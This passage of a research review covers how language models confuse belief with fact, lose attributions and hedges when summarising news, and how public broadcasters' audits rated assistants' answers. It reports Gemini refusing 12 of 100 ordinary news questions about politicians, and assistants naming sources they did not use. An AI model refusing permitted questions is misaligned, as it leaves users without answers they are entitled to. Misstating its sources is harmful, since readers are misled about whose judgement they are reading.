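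| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Drop when a first-person belief is false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Drop when a third-person belief is false | 1.6% | 15.5% |

Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o confirmed that users held a belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. For DeepSeek R1, the rate was over 90% for true beliefs and 14.4% for false ones. The models tended to correct the user instead of answering. James Zou, the study's senior author, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If a user says they believe humans use only 10% of their brains and then asks what fraction they believe humans use, ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth and asks for clarification.

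The third-person results matter more for news, because reports attribute views to people such as ministers and economists. The newer models averaged 95% on false beliefs held by a third person, compared with 62.6% on false beliefs held by the user. In columns and interviews, the "I" in "I believe" is the columnist or interviewee. In KaBLE it is always the user, so the test doesn't show whether a model would confuse a columnist or interviewee with the user.

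Dolan reports that adding the word "really" cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on users' false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. The drop may be partly reasonable, since "Do I really believe that?" invites doubt in ordinary conversation.

Models rarely detected the contradiction when someone claimed to "know" something false, a weakness more relevant to news. Politicians often say "we know that" before a contested claim. A model should treat those words as part of the claim, even though "know" normally implies that what follows is true.

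### What happens when the wording changes

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) asked KaBLE's question about the user's own beliefs using 18 expressions, including "believe". They tested ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. For each expression, they calculated the gap between accuracy on true claims and on false ones.

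When users introduced a claim with "I believe", the models were on average 28 percentage points more accurate if the claim was true than if it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", the models were instead 14 points more accurate on false claims. Stated confidence mattered only at the extreme. The five largest models were at least 73% accurate when users said they were 0% to 80% confident, but their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points when users said they were 100% confident.

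The models' written reasoning suggests that they make mistakes because they check whether the claim is true instead of who holds it. In a sample of 9,000 responses, 43% checked the claim itself. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for responses that didn't check it. For example, one user said they supposed that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. When asked whether the user supposed this, Gemma 3 12B accurately replied that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, but wrongly concluded that the answer was no.

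To test whether fact-checking caused wrong answers or only occurred alongside them, Nguyen and Salim added instructions that required, permitted or forbade it. The table shows average accuracy on false claims.

| Expression | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
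| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

They also examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier word when it generates a new one. All ten models gave the claim a larger share of attention before wrong answers than before right ones, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. They then lowered the attention scores between the answer and the claim. Llama 3.1 8B became better at confirming beliefs (from 73.9% to 82.4%) and lost only about a point at judging whether the same claims were true. None of the other nine gained more than about a point, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse. Attention to the claim therefore seems to cause errors in one model, but the experiment gives little reason to think this is true of models in general.

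The instruction experiment changes how KaBLE should be read. With the word "believe", Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B's score on false claims rose from 33% to 96% after one sentence of instruction. A model that can't separate a belief from a fact would not improve so much. Nguyen and Salim call the problem task confusion, meaning that the model answers whether X is true when asked whether the user believes X. The question is also odd, since people who have just stated a belief seldom ask whether they hold it, and a listener could reasonably suspect that they want the claim checked.

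KaBLE's description of what models do by default still holds. Users don't normally tell an assistant that its job is "not fact checking", and even with that instruction the models were less accurate on false claims (80.7%) than on true ones (94.5%) for the four verbs in the table's first row. Without the instruction, newer models did not always do better. The 35B version of Qwen 3.5, a 2026 family, did far worse than the older Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 93%. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models such as GPT or Claude, or beliefs held by third parties, so their results do not change KaBLE's most relevant finding for news.

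### When a model adopts the claim

When models fail on KaBLE, they typically reject a claim and also deny that anyone believes it. An assistant reading the news can make the opposite mistake, accepting a claim as fact and failing to attribute it to the speaker.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* by giving models false statements in 19 forms. They replaced the correct answer with a wrong one in each of 3,462 facts. A model might read "My brother believes the capital of France is London" and then have to say whether the capital is Paris and whether it is London. They counted the model as persuaded only if it rejected Paris and accepted London. They excluded facts that a model didn't already know, and 16 models then had enough answers to analyse.

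Reports of someone's belief and statements with "might" influenced the models less than most other forms of statement did. Appeals to authority, such as "According to the World Factbook", influenced them more. Giving a reference book more weight is sensible, but reporters also use "according to" for interested parties, such as a ministry. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of the named source's reputation.

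In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models were harder to persuade, perhaps because they had stored the right answer more firmly. That protection is weaker for news. A model has no stored knowledge of whether a tariff announced yesterday will raise prices, so it can't check a minister's prediction against its memory.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar limitation. Open models read a short text that gave both the colour Anna thinks a cup is and its real colour. When they had to complete "The cup is", they defaulted to the real colour. News articles often give only the equivalent of Anna's opinion, with no narrator to state what is true.

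### Stance on a subject

Stance detection asks whether a text is for, against or neutral on a given subject, which researchers call the target. The sentence "This formula punishes the poorest countries" is against the tariff formula without saying so outright. On VAST, an English collection with 3,006 test items, *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) reports macro-F1 scores of 0.78 for GPT-5.6, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 0.74 for both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. These four models labelled between a fifth and a quarter of the items incorrectly. Jev, the model the experiment was designed to evaluate, matched GPT-5.6 at about 2% of the cost.

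Texts that take no side can be especially difficult. In one track of *StanceEval 2026* (2026), a contest for stance detection systems, the organisers prompted Qwen 2.5, an older model, without giving it examples. Its F1 averaged 0.7475 over the "favor" and "against" classes, but 0.6101 once they included texts with no stance. The F1 for that third class must therefore have been:

3 × 0.6101 − 2 × 0.7475 = 0.34

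A system this weak on neutral texts would be a poor judge of news reports, many of which take no position of their own.

News articles add a further problem, because they contain the stances of the people they quote. For *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,000 Korean articles on 47 issues, with an average of 7.6 direct quotations each. They included analysis and opinion pieces but not straight news. Annotators labelled the stance of each whole article and of its headline, first paragraph, last paragraph and quotations.

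Three of the articles concern South Korea's ban on dog meat. One quotes campaigners celebrating and the industry protesting, and the annotators labelled it neutral. Another opens with the worries of people in the trade and closes with a vendor who can't cover the rent. The annotators labelled it "oppositional", although in the passages they published, the writer never says the ban is wrong. Their guidelines treat the choice of sources and quotations as a sign of an article's stance, which is a reasonable way to study media bias. But an assistant that used such a label to write "the newspaper opposes the ban" would be attributing the vendor's opinion to the paper. Assistants made a similar mistake in the public broadcasters' audits, where they attributed opinions to broadcasters that the broadcasters had not expressed.

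Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly identified the stance of a whole article 66% of the time at best. When Lee and colleagues added stance labels for the article's separate parts, predicted by a small fine-tuned model, accuracy rose to 68%. With the annotators' labels for the parts, Gemini reached 78%, and EXAONE, a small fine-tuned model, had the best result at 84%. More accurate labels for the parts would therefore help Gemini, but would not eliminate its errors. The predicted labels for quotations contributed almost nothing. The researchers suspect that quotations are so short and subtle that their stance is hard to identify.

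Among 323 articles that supported their target, Gemini without the inserted labels classified 128 as neutral and 48 as oppositional. It could easily mistake a supportive article for an oppositional one if the article quotes opponents at length. On a German collection, the researchers' method reached 61%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 scores on VAST come from a different task, so they don't show how much better current models would do on full articles.

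### From test sentences to news articles

KaBLE's 95% for third-person beliefs is best read as an upper limit for news articles. Its questions repeat the statement word for word right after the model reads it, so a model can often answer by matching the two. In the sample of reasoning that Nguyen and Salim examined, 17% of responses did little more than note the repetition. A news article, by contrast, may name an economist in the second paragraph, call her "she" in the fifth, and quote a minister who disagrees in between. Someone who asks about the article later will probably not use its exact words.

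KaBLE and the experiment by Du and colleagues also differ from editorial opinion in the claims they use. Their statements can be checked in a reference book, so the researchers could tell when a model had been misled. An opinion such as "The tariff formula is flawed" can't be checked that way. A model's habit of fact-checking may therefore interfere less with opinions than with factual errors. But the model also has less reason to avoid endorsing an opinion, since it has no fact that contradicts it.

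FactBank has the more realistic sentences, which combine several sources and events, but it requires models to produce an annotation that no news reader would ask for. The Korean collection has whole articles, but its main label is the overall stance, which a model can get right even if it confuses two speakers. Neither measures how often a model credits an opinion to the wrong person when answering an ordinary question about an article.

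Automated scoring makes such a measurement harder, because the judge can make the same mistake as the model. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents. When one agent reported a teammate's false claim, an automated judge could count it as the reporting agent's error. A judge with this fault would mark down an assistant for accurately reporting that a minister had said something untrue, and the assistant could raise its score by omitting the minister's statement.

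## What happens to opinion when a model summarises a single article?

When someone asks an assistant to summarise an article they have open, the model receives the text directly, so if the summary presents an economist's opinion as fact, a bad search can't be the cause. Recent summarisers rarely invent claims. They more often make it unclear who made a claim or how cautiously they made it, and many automatic accuracy checks miss this.

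### How an opinion turns into a fact

This paragraph is invented, as are the newspaper and the economist in it:

> The government's new tariff formula may raise food prices by as much as 3% next year, according to Maria Lund, an economist who advises a farmers' union. "The formula is flawed," she told the Courier. The trade minister disagreed and said prices would probably hold steady. The tariff took effect on 1 April.

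A summariser has to cut something, and the words that attribute an opinion to a person are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. Each row of the table shows one way a summary can go wrong.

| Change | Sentence in the summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping "according to" | The formula may raise food prices by as much as 3% next year. | Lund's forecast becomes the article's own |
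| Replacing the speaker with the outlet | The Courier calls the formula flawed. | The newspaper took no position |
| Removing hedges | Lund says the formula will raise food prices by 3%. | "May" and "as much as" are gone |
| Merging the quotation with the narration | The flawed formula took effect on 1 April. | Lund's judgement becomes part of a plain fact |
| Choosing one side | An economist says the formula is flawed and may raise food prices. | The minister's reply is missing |

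A model that made three of these changes in one sentence could write "The flawed tariff formula will raise food prices by 3%", which reads like the newspaper's own finding. The last sentence in the table contains nothing false, but it misleads by leaving out the minister and Lund's work for a farmers' union.

*TofuEval* (2024), a test of how well models summarise dialogue, includes an error type called "Stating Opinion-as-Fact". It applies when a summary presents someone's opinion without a word such as "might" or "probably". That covers "The flawed formula took effect on 1 April", but not the first row of the table, which omits Lund but keeps "may".

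### Whether the author's own view survives

A summary of an opinion piece can lose or distort the author's view without misquoting anyone. *P^3SUM* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether summaries keep an article's political leaning. Six systems, including two versions of GPT-3.5, summarised 500 news articles, and a classifier labelled each article and summary as left, centre or right. The label changed in more than half of the summaries.

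That figure probably overstates the problem. When the researchers ran the classifier on summaries written by people, the label changed in 57% of cases in one standard collection and 61% in another, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. By the classifier's labels, 38% of the human summaries in the BBC collection turned a left-leaning article into a right-leaning sentence. The classifier, built on American political news, more likely misread single sentences from the BBC.

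Liu and colleagues also built a summariser designed to preserve the article's leaning. It starts with random noise and refines the whole summary over many steps. At each step, the classifier compares the draft's leaning with the article's, and the system adjusts the draft to reduce any difference. This kept the label in about 55% of summaries on all three collections. The best rival reached 49% on one collection and came within two points on the others. The label still changed in almost half the summaries, even though the classifier that scored them had also guided the drafting. Telling other models to preserve the author's perspective had mixed effects. It raised the success rate of Falcon, an open model, by 6 points on one collection and lowered it by 2 on another.

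A much larger test of current products found less drift. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary features of three browsers (Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet). In February and March 2026, they collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. GPT-5.2 rated the slant of each article and summary. About 31% of slanted articles received a less slanted summary, and 95% of neutral articles received a neutral one. The raters, articles and summary lengths differ from those in the 2023 experiment, so the comparison doesn't show how much models have improved.

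A less slanted summary may still be faithful. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore the ideology of views that a text only quotes or describes. "The columnist argues that the tariff is unfair" should therefore count as neutral, although it reports the column correctly. A summary that left out the columnist's argument would also count as neutral, so the slant score can't distinguish between attributing an opinion and omitting it.

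Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet showed no significant difference between the two. Xia and colleagues compared the wording of some summaries to find out why. In one case, Comet wrote that an article argues that blaming Trump for something is misleading. Edge wrote that the article discusses whether Trump is responsible before giving the author's argument, which makes an article with a firm position sound like an open inquiry.

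A summary can also name who holds a view but weaken the view. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) gives the example of an article that quotes campaign groups strongly condemning an American climate plan. A summary that says only that the groups "criticized" the plan is accurate but much milder.

One study had models summarise 60 news articles in up to 200 words. The articles contained 4.27 quotations on average, and summaries from a plain prompt contained 1.15. The word limit explains only part of this drop. When the prompt told models to list an article's morally loaded words first and then preserve them, the summaries contained 3.98 quotations under the same limit. But this method could also add moral language to neutral passages. Eight media and communication experts compared summaries of 24 articles, and 23% of the comments on this method's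 summaries concerned such additions, compared with 3% for the plain prompt.

Models also add interpretation without being asked to. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 summaries that 27 older systems wrote of BBC articles. Three GPT models voted on whether each summary pushed one interpretation of events. For example, a human summary reported a study's finding that South African shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while a model's summary described "a growing scandal". Larger models such as GPT-4 often pushed one interpretation in a greater share of their summaries than human writers did, especially in political news, where the human rate was already about 53%.

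Some of this framing may have come from the articles, because Pastorino and Moosavi compared the models' summaries with human summaries rather than with the full text. Experts who checked a sample also rejected the label for 22% of the summaries that the GPT models had labelled as framed. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compares summaries with their sources, which were media interviews and product reviews. Most of the models changed the framing, for example from neutral to positive, in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%.

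### Lost limits and hedges

The most detailed evidence on how summaries lose a source's caution comes from summaries of research, where authors tend to limit their claims carefully. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

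One trial, for example, found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, without mentioning the 26-week period or the placebo.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many more of the 100 summaries had one.

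| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

For most models, asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely, and across the whole experiment it nearly doubled the odds of one. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

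A summary can be short without broadening the original's conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the original articles, while the models' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the experts' did.

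The measure is strict, since changing "lowered" to "lowers" makes a conclusion count as broad. It also measures scope rather than hedging, and many of the broader claims still contained words such as "may" or "suggests". In the invented example, a model could keep Lund's "may" but turn her one-year forecast into a claim that such tariffs may raise food prices in general.

Of the three kinds of broad conclusion, a recommendation that the researchers never made is the closest to editorializing. These were also rare, as the four older models in the experiment turned a description into a recommendation in at most 10 of 200 summaries, whichever prompt they received. All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier.

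Xia and colleagues also found weakened hedging in news summaries. They read 70 articles that expressed no fear but received fearful summaries from all three browsers. The most common reason was that the summaries condensed criticism or threats and weakened the hedges around them. An MSNBC article discussed promised payments called "DOGE dividend checks" over 20 paragraphs, with quotations from both sides. The summaries opened with short, explicit claims, for example that the article "explains" that the payments are almost certainly not going to happen. Like "pointed out", "explains" presents the claim as true. Because the researchers selected these articles for their fearful summaries, the sample doesn't show how often hedges disappear.

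### How often summaries confuse speakers

To measure accuracy, Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and compare each one with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article didn't support. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3%, and Chrome had the lowest, at 76.6%.

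The researchers then checked 880 sentences from 90 summaries by hand and found 163 that the source article contradicted or did not confirm. The largest group was attribution errors, which affected 51 sentences, or 5.8% of all those checked and roughly one for every two summaries. Only 9 sentences contained made-up claims.

Many of these errors arose when a summary combined statements from several speakers and attributed all of them to each speaker. In one article, a rights advocate gave details of planned immigration raids in Chicago, including the use of about 200 agents and sweeps before dawn. Local officials had said only that raids were expected in several cities. The summary attributed the details to "rights advocates and local officials".

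Xia and colleagues call most of the inaccuracies they found relatively minor. That is fair for many, but this one gives an activist's claim official backing. They did not separate opinions from factual claims, so the 5.8% figure does not measure how often browsers misattribute opinions.

### Why accuracy checks can miss the error

Many automatic checks split a summary into short claims and calculate what share of them the source supports. Suppose the summary of the invented paragraph includes "The formula is flawed". The article contains those words in a quotation from Lund, so a check that tests only whether the claim appears in the article will pass it. To reject the claim, the check would also have to identify the speaker.

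Other checks generate questions and compare the answers found in the article with those found in the summary. "What is flawed?" has the same answer in both, so the check reveals the error only if the program also generates the question "Who says the formula is flawed?"

The splitting step can also remove an attribution that the summary got right. *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023) describes a program that splits "Witness memories don't get better with time, she said" into a main statement about memory and a linked note that she said it. If a checker used only the main statement, it would treat a summary that kept "she said" the same as one that dropped it. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) warns that splitting can also add or omit claims, which distorts scores that rely on it, such as the widely used FActScore. To avoid losing attributions, the prompt in *CREDENCE* (2026)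 tells the model to keep reporting verbs, and the method checks for them with a list of 27 verbs.

Xia and colleagues also told GPT-5.5 to preserve attribution and hedging when it split the summaries, but to ignore an article's author, type and outlet when it checked the sentences. A summary would therefore lose no points for describing an editorial as a news report. It would also lose none for repeating an editorial's judgement without attribution, because the editorial states the judgement as true. Summaries of articles from Reason, a libertarian magazine that publishes a lot of commentary, had the highest average accuracy of all 15 outlets (87.0%, compared with 81.8% for the Associated Press). This may be because commentary has fewer speakers to mix up and the check accepts the writer's opinions as supported claims.

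Checking one sentence at a time also can't detect that the minister's reply is missing. Liu and colleagues report factuality scores between 0.84 and 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three of the systems that often changed an article's leaning. They observe that the summaries used real content from the article but selected certain sides of the argument. Liscio and colleagues asked crowd workers how well summaries preserved the morally loaded passages of an article. The workers' ratings did not correlate significantly with any of three standard automatic scores.

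Checking whether a summary has lost an article's opinions would require listing the article's main views and who holds them, then looking for both in the summary. It would also require establishing whether the article is an opinion piece, since its author would then be one of the people whose views are listed.

### Apple's notification summaries

The best-known failure of AI news summaries mainly involved factual errors. In October 2024, Apple introduced a feature that combines several iPhone notifications, including alerts from news apps, into one short summary. It works from headlines rather than whole articles. Software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote on his blog that he understood the summaries to come from a small, 3-billion-parameter model running on the phone.

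| Summary | What the news was | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| "Netanyahu arrested" (New York Times alert, November 2024) | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest | Fact |
| "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" (BBC alert, December 2024) | Mangione, a murder suspect, was in custody and had not shot himself | Fact |
| "vaccine lawyer helps pick health officials" (December 2024) | The lawyer opposes vaccines | A person's stance |

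Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* gives the third example, which the blogger found on his own phone. It comes closest to an error about opinion because it hides the lawyer's position, but it doesn't present his opinion as fact. In the notification about Mangione, 9to5Mac reported that the next item was "Syrian mother hopes Assad pays the price", which correctly attributes an opinion to the mother.

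The false report about Mangione appeared under the BBC's name, so readers had reason to think the BBC had published it. MacRumors reported in *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024) that the BBC complained to Apple and that Reporters Without Borders urged the company to disable the feature. Apple first promised changes, then switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps in January 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26*.

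Apple's notification summaries for news returned in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* noted that users could choose which types of app the feature covered, and that only the news and entertainment option carried a warning, in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported more strange summaries of news alerts after the feature returned.

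## What did the public broadcasters' audits find?

In one of the largest international audits of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, journalists found that about 6% of answers had a significant problem distinguishing opinion from fact, and about 24% had at least a minor one. The audit's better-known finding is that 45% of answers had a significant problem of some kind, but missing or misleading links account for much of that figure.

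The broadcasters tested finished products, so a journalist could see that an answer presented an opinion as fact but could not tell whether the model had left out the speaker's name or never received it.

### The BBC's first audit

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news. It published the results in February 2025 as *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*. It took the questions from topics that people had searched for on Google, and favoured those that required understanding rather than a single fact. The questions included "Is vaping bad for you?" and "What did Labour promise?" Each prompt began with "Use BBC News sources where possible." The BBC normally blocks these assistants from its website but lifted the blocks for the test.

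Forty-five BBC journalists reviewed 362 answers on subjects they knew well, without knowing which assistant had written each one. They rated several qualities of each answer, choosing between "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know". They found significant issues in 51% of answers and at least some issues in 91%.

One question was "Is the response clear about what is opinion and what is fact?"

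| Assistant | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 | 29 | 47 | 2 |
| Copilot | 16 | 29 | 38 | 1 |
| Gemini | 11 | 16 | 42 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 32 | 43 | 2 |
| All | 39 | 106 | 170 | 8 |

These ratings add up to 323 instead of 362, and the BBC doesn't explain the difference. Of the 323 answers, 12% had significant issues and another 33% had lesser ones. Copilot did worst, with significant issues in 19% of its answers. Gemini has the fewest ratings partly because it refused 12 of the 100 questions. Most of those 12 named prominent politicians, so Gemini wasn't rated on some of the questions most likely to involve opinion.

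The BBC also counted 23 answers that presented a commentator's opinion as fact, or one side of a debate as the truth, and cited the BBC as the source. They made up 10% of the answers that cited the BBC. More than half came from Perplexity, which had more opportunities to make this mistake because it cited the BBC in every answer, while Gemini did so in only 53%.

Perplexity said the Covid-19 inquiry's report had called the early response to the pandemic in Wales "passive, slow and disjointed". The quote came from Kirsten Heaven, a lawyer representing bereaved families at the inquiry, so Perplexity presented an advocate's criticism as an official finding.

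A single adjective can have a similar effect. ChatGPT and Copilot both called the proposed limits on assisted dying "strict" and cited the BBC. Kim Leadbeater, the member of parliament who put forward the bill, had described them that way, but some people don't believe the safeguards are strict enough.

The assistants also added opinions of their own, often in a closing sentence with no link to a source. Copilot ended its answer about Labour's promises by calling them "a comprehensive plan". Three of the four sources it listed were BBC articles, so a reader could easily have attributed the praise to the BBC.

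### A larger audit by 22 broadcasters

The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 core questions to the free versions of the same four assistants. A typical prompt was "Use NPR sources where possible. Why did the US bomb Yemen?" A total of 271 journalists rated the answers, and the main results are based on 2,709 answers to the core questions.

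The journalists used the same four ratings as before. An issue counted as significant if it had a material effect on the quality being rated. For accuracy, that meant it could materially mislead the reader. The question about opinion was now "Is the response clear about what is someone's opinion and what is fact?", and they also judged whether the answer credited opinions to the right people.

| Quality | Answers with significant issues | Lowest and highest broadcaster |
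|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | 45% | 26%, 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14%, 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8%, 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4%, 24% |
| Opinion and fact | 6% | 1%, 17% |
| Editorialization | 6% | 2%, 15% |

Sourcing problems contributed most to the headline figure. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. DW, the German international broadcaster and one of the participants, reported that the assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time. The ratings don't fully support that claim, because an answer without any direct link counted as having a significant sourcing issue even if every sentence in it was accurate.

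The four assistants had similar results on distinguishing opinion from fact. The table also shows significant editorialization, which the broadcasters rated only in answers that used or referred to their own content.

| Assistant | Answers | Significant, opinion and fact | Lesser, opinion and fact | Either | Significant editorialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 51 | 131 | 27% | 17 of 469 (4%) |
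| Copilot | 675 | 40 | 100 | 21% | 19 of 564 (3%) |
| Gemini | 675 | 41 | 122 | 24% | 64 of 568 (11%) |
| Perplexity | 681 | 44 | 121 | 24% | 41 of 620 (7%) |
| All | 2,709 | 176 | 474 | 24% | 141 of 2,221 (6%) |

Copilot's low total may be partly due to its short answers, which leave less room for opinions. It had the most trouble with context, with significant issues in 23% of its answers. Of the 176 significant problems with opinion and fact, 107 involved the broadcaster's own content. The rest arose elsewhere, such as when an assistant drew on another publisher.

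Some answers may have had significant issues with both opinion and editorialization, so adding the two totals could count them twice. If no answer had both, 317 answers (12%) were affected. The share with at least one of these problems is between 6% and 12%.

### Differences between broadcasters, questions and years

Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers in each language it worked in. The share with a significant opinion problem ranged from 1%, or about one answer, to 17%, or about 20 answers. If all the broadcasters had faced the same underlying rate of 6.5%, chance alone would have put nearly all of them between 2% and 11%. So either the assistants are worse in some languages or some journalists were stricter than others. The EBU thinks differences in how broadcasters applied the scale probably contributed, and it warns that the study wasn't designed to compare countries.

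The rate must also depend on the question. The 30 core questions came from real searches, and some, such as "Who is the Pope?", leave hardly any room for opinion. Excluding sourcing issues, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The EBU lists the Orbán question among those that require a clear separation of fact and opinion. It didn't publish the opinion ratings for each question, but the rate is probably above 6% for disputed subjects.

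For the BBC alone, the share of answers with significant opinion problems fell from 12% in the first audit to 3% (about seven of 237 answers) in the second. The fall is too large to put down to chance, and it happened even though the BBC had switched from mostly paid products to free ones. But the questions had also changed. Only the first audit deliberately avoided simple requests for facts, and the EBU says it had to choose its questions further in advance, which meant fewer fast-moving stories. Some of the improvement is likely to be real, but the two audits can't show how much.

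### What the errors look like

The EBU's companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the errors into numbered types. Type 4.1 is a failure to signal that a statement is an opinion. Type 4.2 is crediting an opinion to the wrong person or organisation, or describing it misleadingly. Type 5.1 is editorialization, where the judgement is the assistant's own.

Copilot's answer to Czech Radio about what NATO does is an example of type 4.1. Copilot stated as fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", but its source was an interview with Alexandr Vondra, a Czech politician. Few sentences in an interview repeat the speaker's name, so a program that extracts a single sentence can easily lose the attribution.

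The toolkit's other example of type 4.1 comes from Radio-Canada, which asked Copilot how President Trump had calculated his tariffs. Copilot replied that the United States was matching its trading partners' tariffs and taking their subsidies, taxes and regulations into account. This was the White House's explanation, and several economists had refuted it. The claim is a factual statement by Pew's definition, because evidence can disprove it. The EBU's category of opinion is broader and includes disputed claims by interested parties. The broader category makes sense in an audit of news answers, because adding "according to the White House" would have fixed the sentence whether the claim was a factual statement or an opinion.

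The clearest case of type 4.2 involves SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster. Asked whether Orbán is a dictator, Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources", argue that his reforms have undermined democratic institutions. SVT had reported other people's criticism. Gemini ended by saying that many commentators, including SVT, point out that Orbán is dismantling liberal democracy, but it linked that sentence to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank. SVT's journalist called the answer "deeply troubling". The answer presented SVT, which is supposed to be impartial, as a critic of Orbán.

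Other answers confused one speaker with another. ChatGPT said President Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". The article it cited, from the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, clearly attributed the words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. This error matters less than the one about SVT because both politicians belong to the same government.

The toolkit's example of type 5.1 is an answer to the same question about tariffs. ChatGPT, citing the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, wrote that Trump had often used "simplistic, even flawed, methods". RTBF's journalist noted that RTBF itself had used neither word. This resembles the invented example in which an assistant calls a formula flawed without any support in its source. But the journalist's comment doesn't establish whether an economist quoted in the articles had used the words. If one had, the error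 would belong to type 4.2, because ChatGPT would have attributed a person's real opinion to a publisher.

Perplexity gave the German broadcaster ZDF a similar answer, that the tariffs followed a "politically motivated formula". Neither of the ZDF articles it cited contained that description. These two answers added criticism of the tariffs, while Copilot's answer to Radio-Canada repeated the government's defence of them. The examples don't show a consistent political bias, but in each case a reader would not have known whose judgement the answer contained.

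The opinion ratings don't cover every way an assistant can mishandle opinions in its sources. Asked about Chinese exports, Copilot cited a Czech Radio article about a debate between two people with opposing views but mentioned only one view. The toolkit classifies this as missing context. The editorialization ratings also don't cover every judgement an assistant adds, because they exclude the 488 answers that did not refer to the broadcaster's content.

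Some of the journalists' own decisions are debatable. ARD, another German broadcaster, objected to an answer in which Gemini credited ARD's news programme with saying that it is "crucial" to limit the rise in temperatures and that slowing climate change requires cutting emissions rapidly to zero. The first claim is a widely shared value judgement, but the second is much closer to a scientific conclusion. ARD had good reason to complain, since Gemini gave no link to any ARD article that made either claim, but calling both claims editorialization confuses a sourcing error with an error about opinion.

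### Doubts about the figures

The test questions began with instructions such as "Use SVT sources where possible," which few people would include in their own questions. The instruction may have encouraged assistants to name the broadcaster whether or not they had used its articles, so the phrase "Critics, including SVT" could be a product of the test. Journalists found incorrect or unverifiable claims about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers, typically phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link to RTVE. No other assistant exceeded 4%. The EBU accepts that Gemini may have been naming broadcasters to follow the instruction without using their articles.

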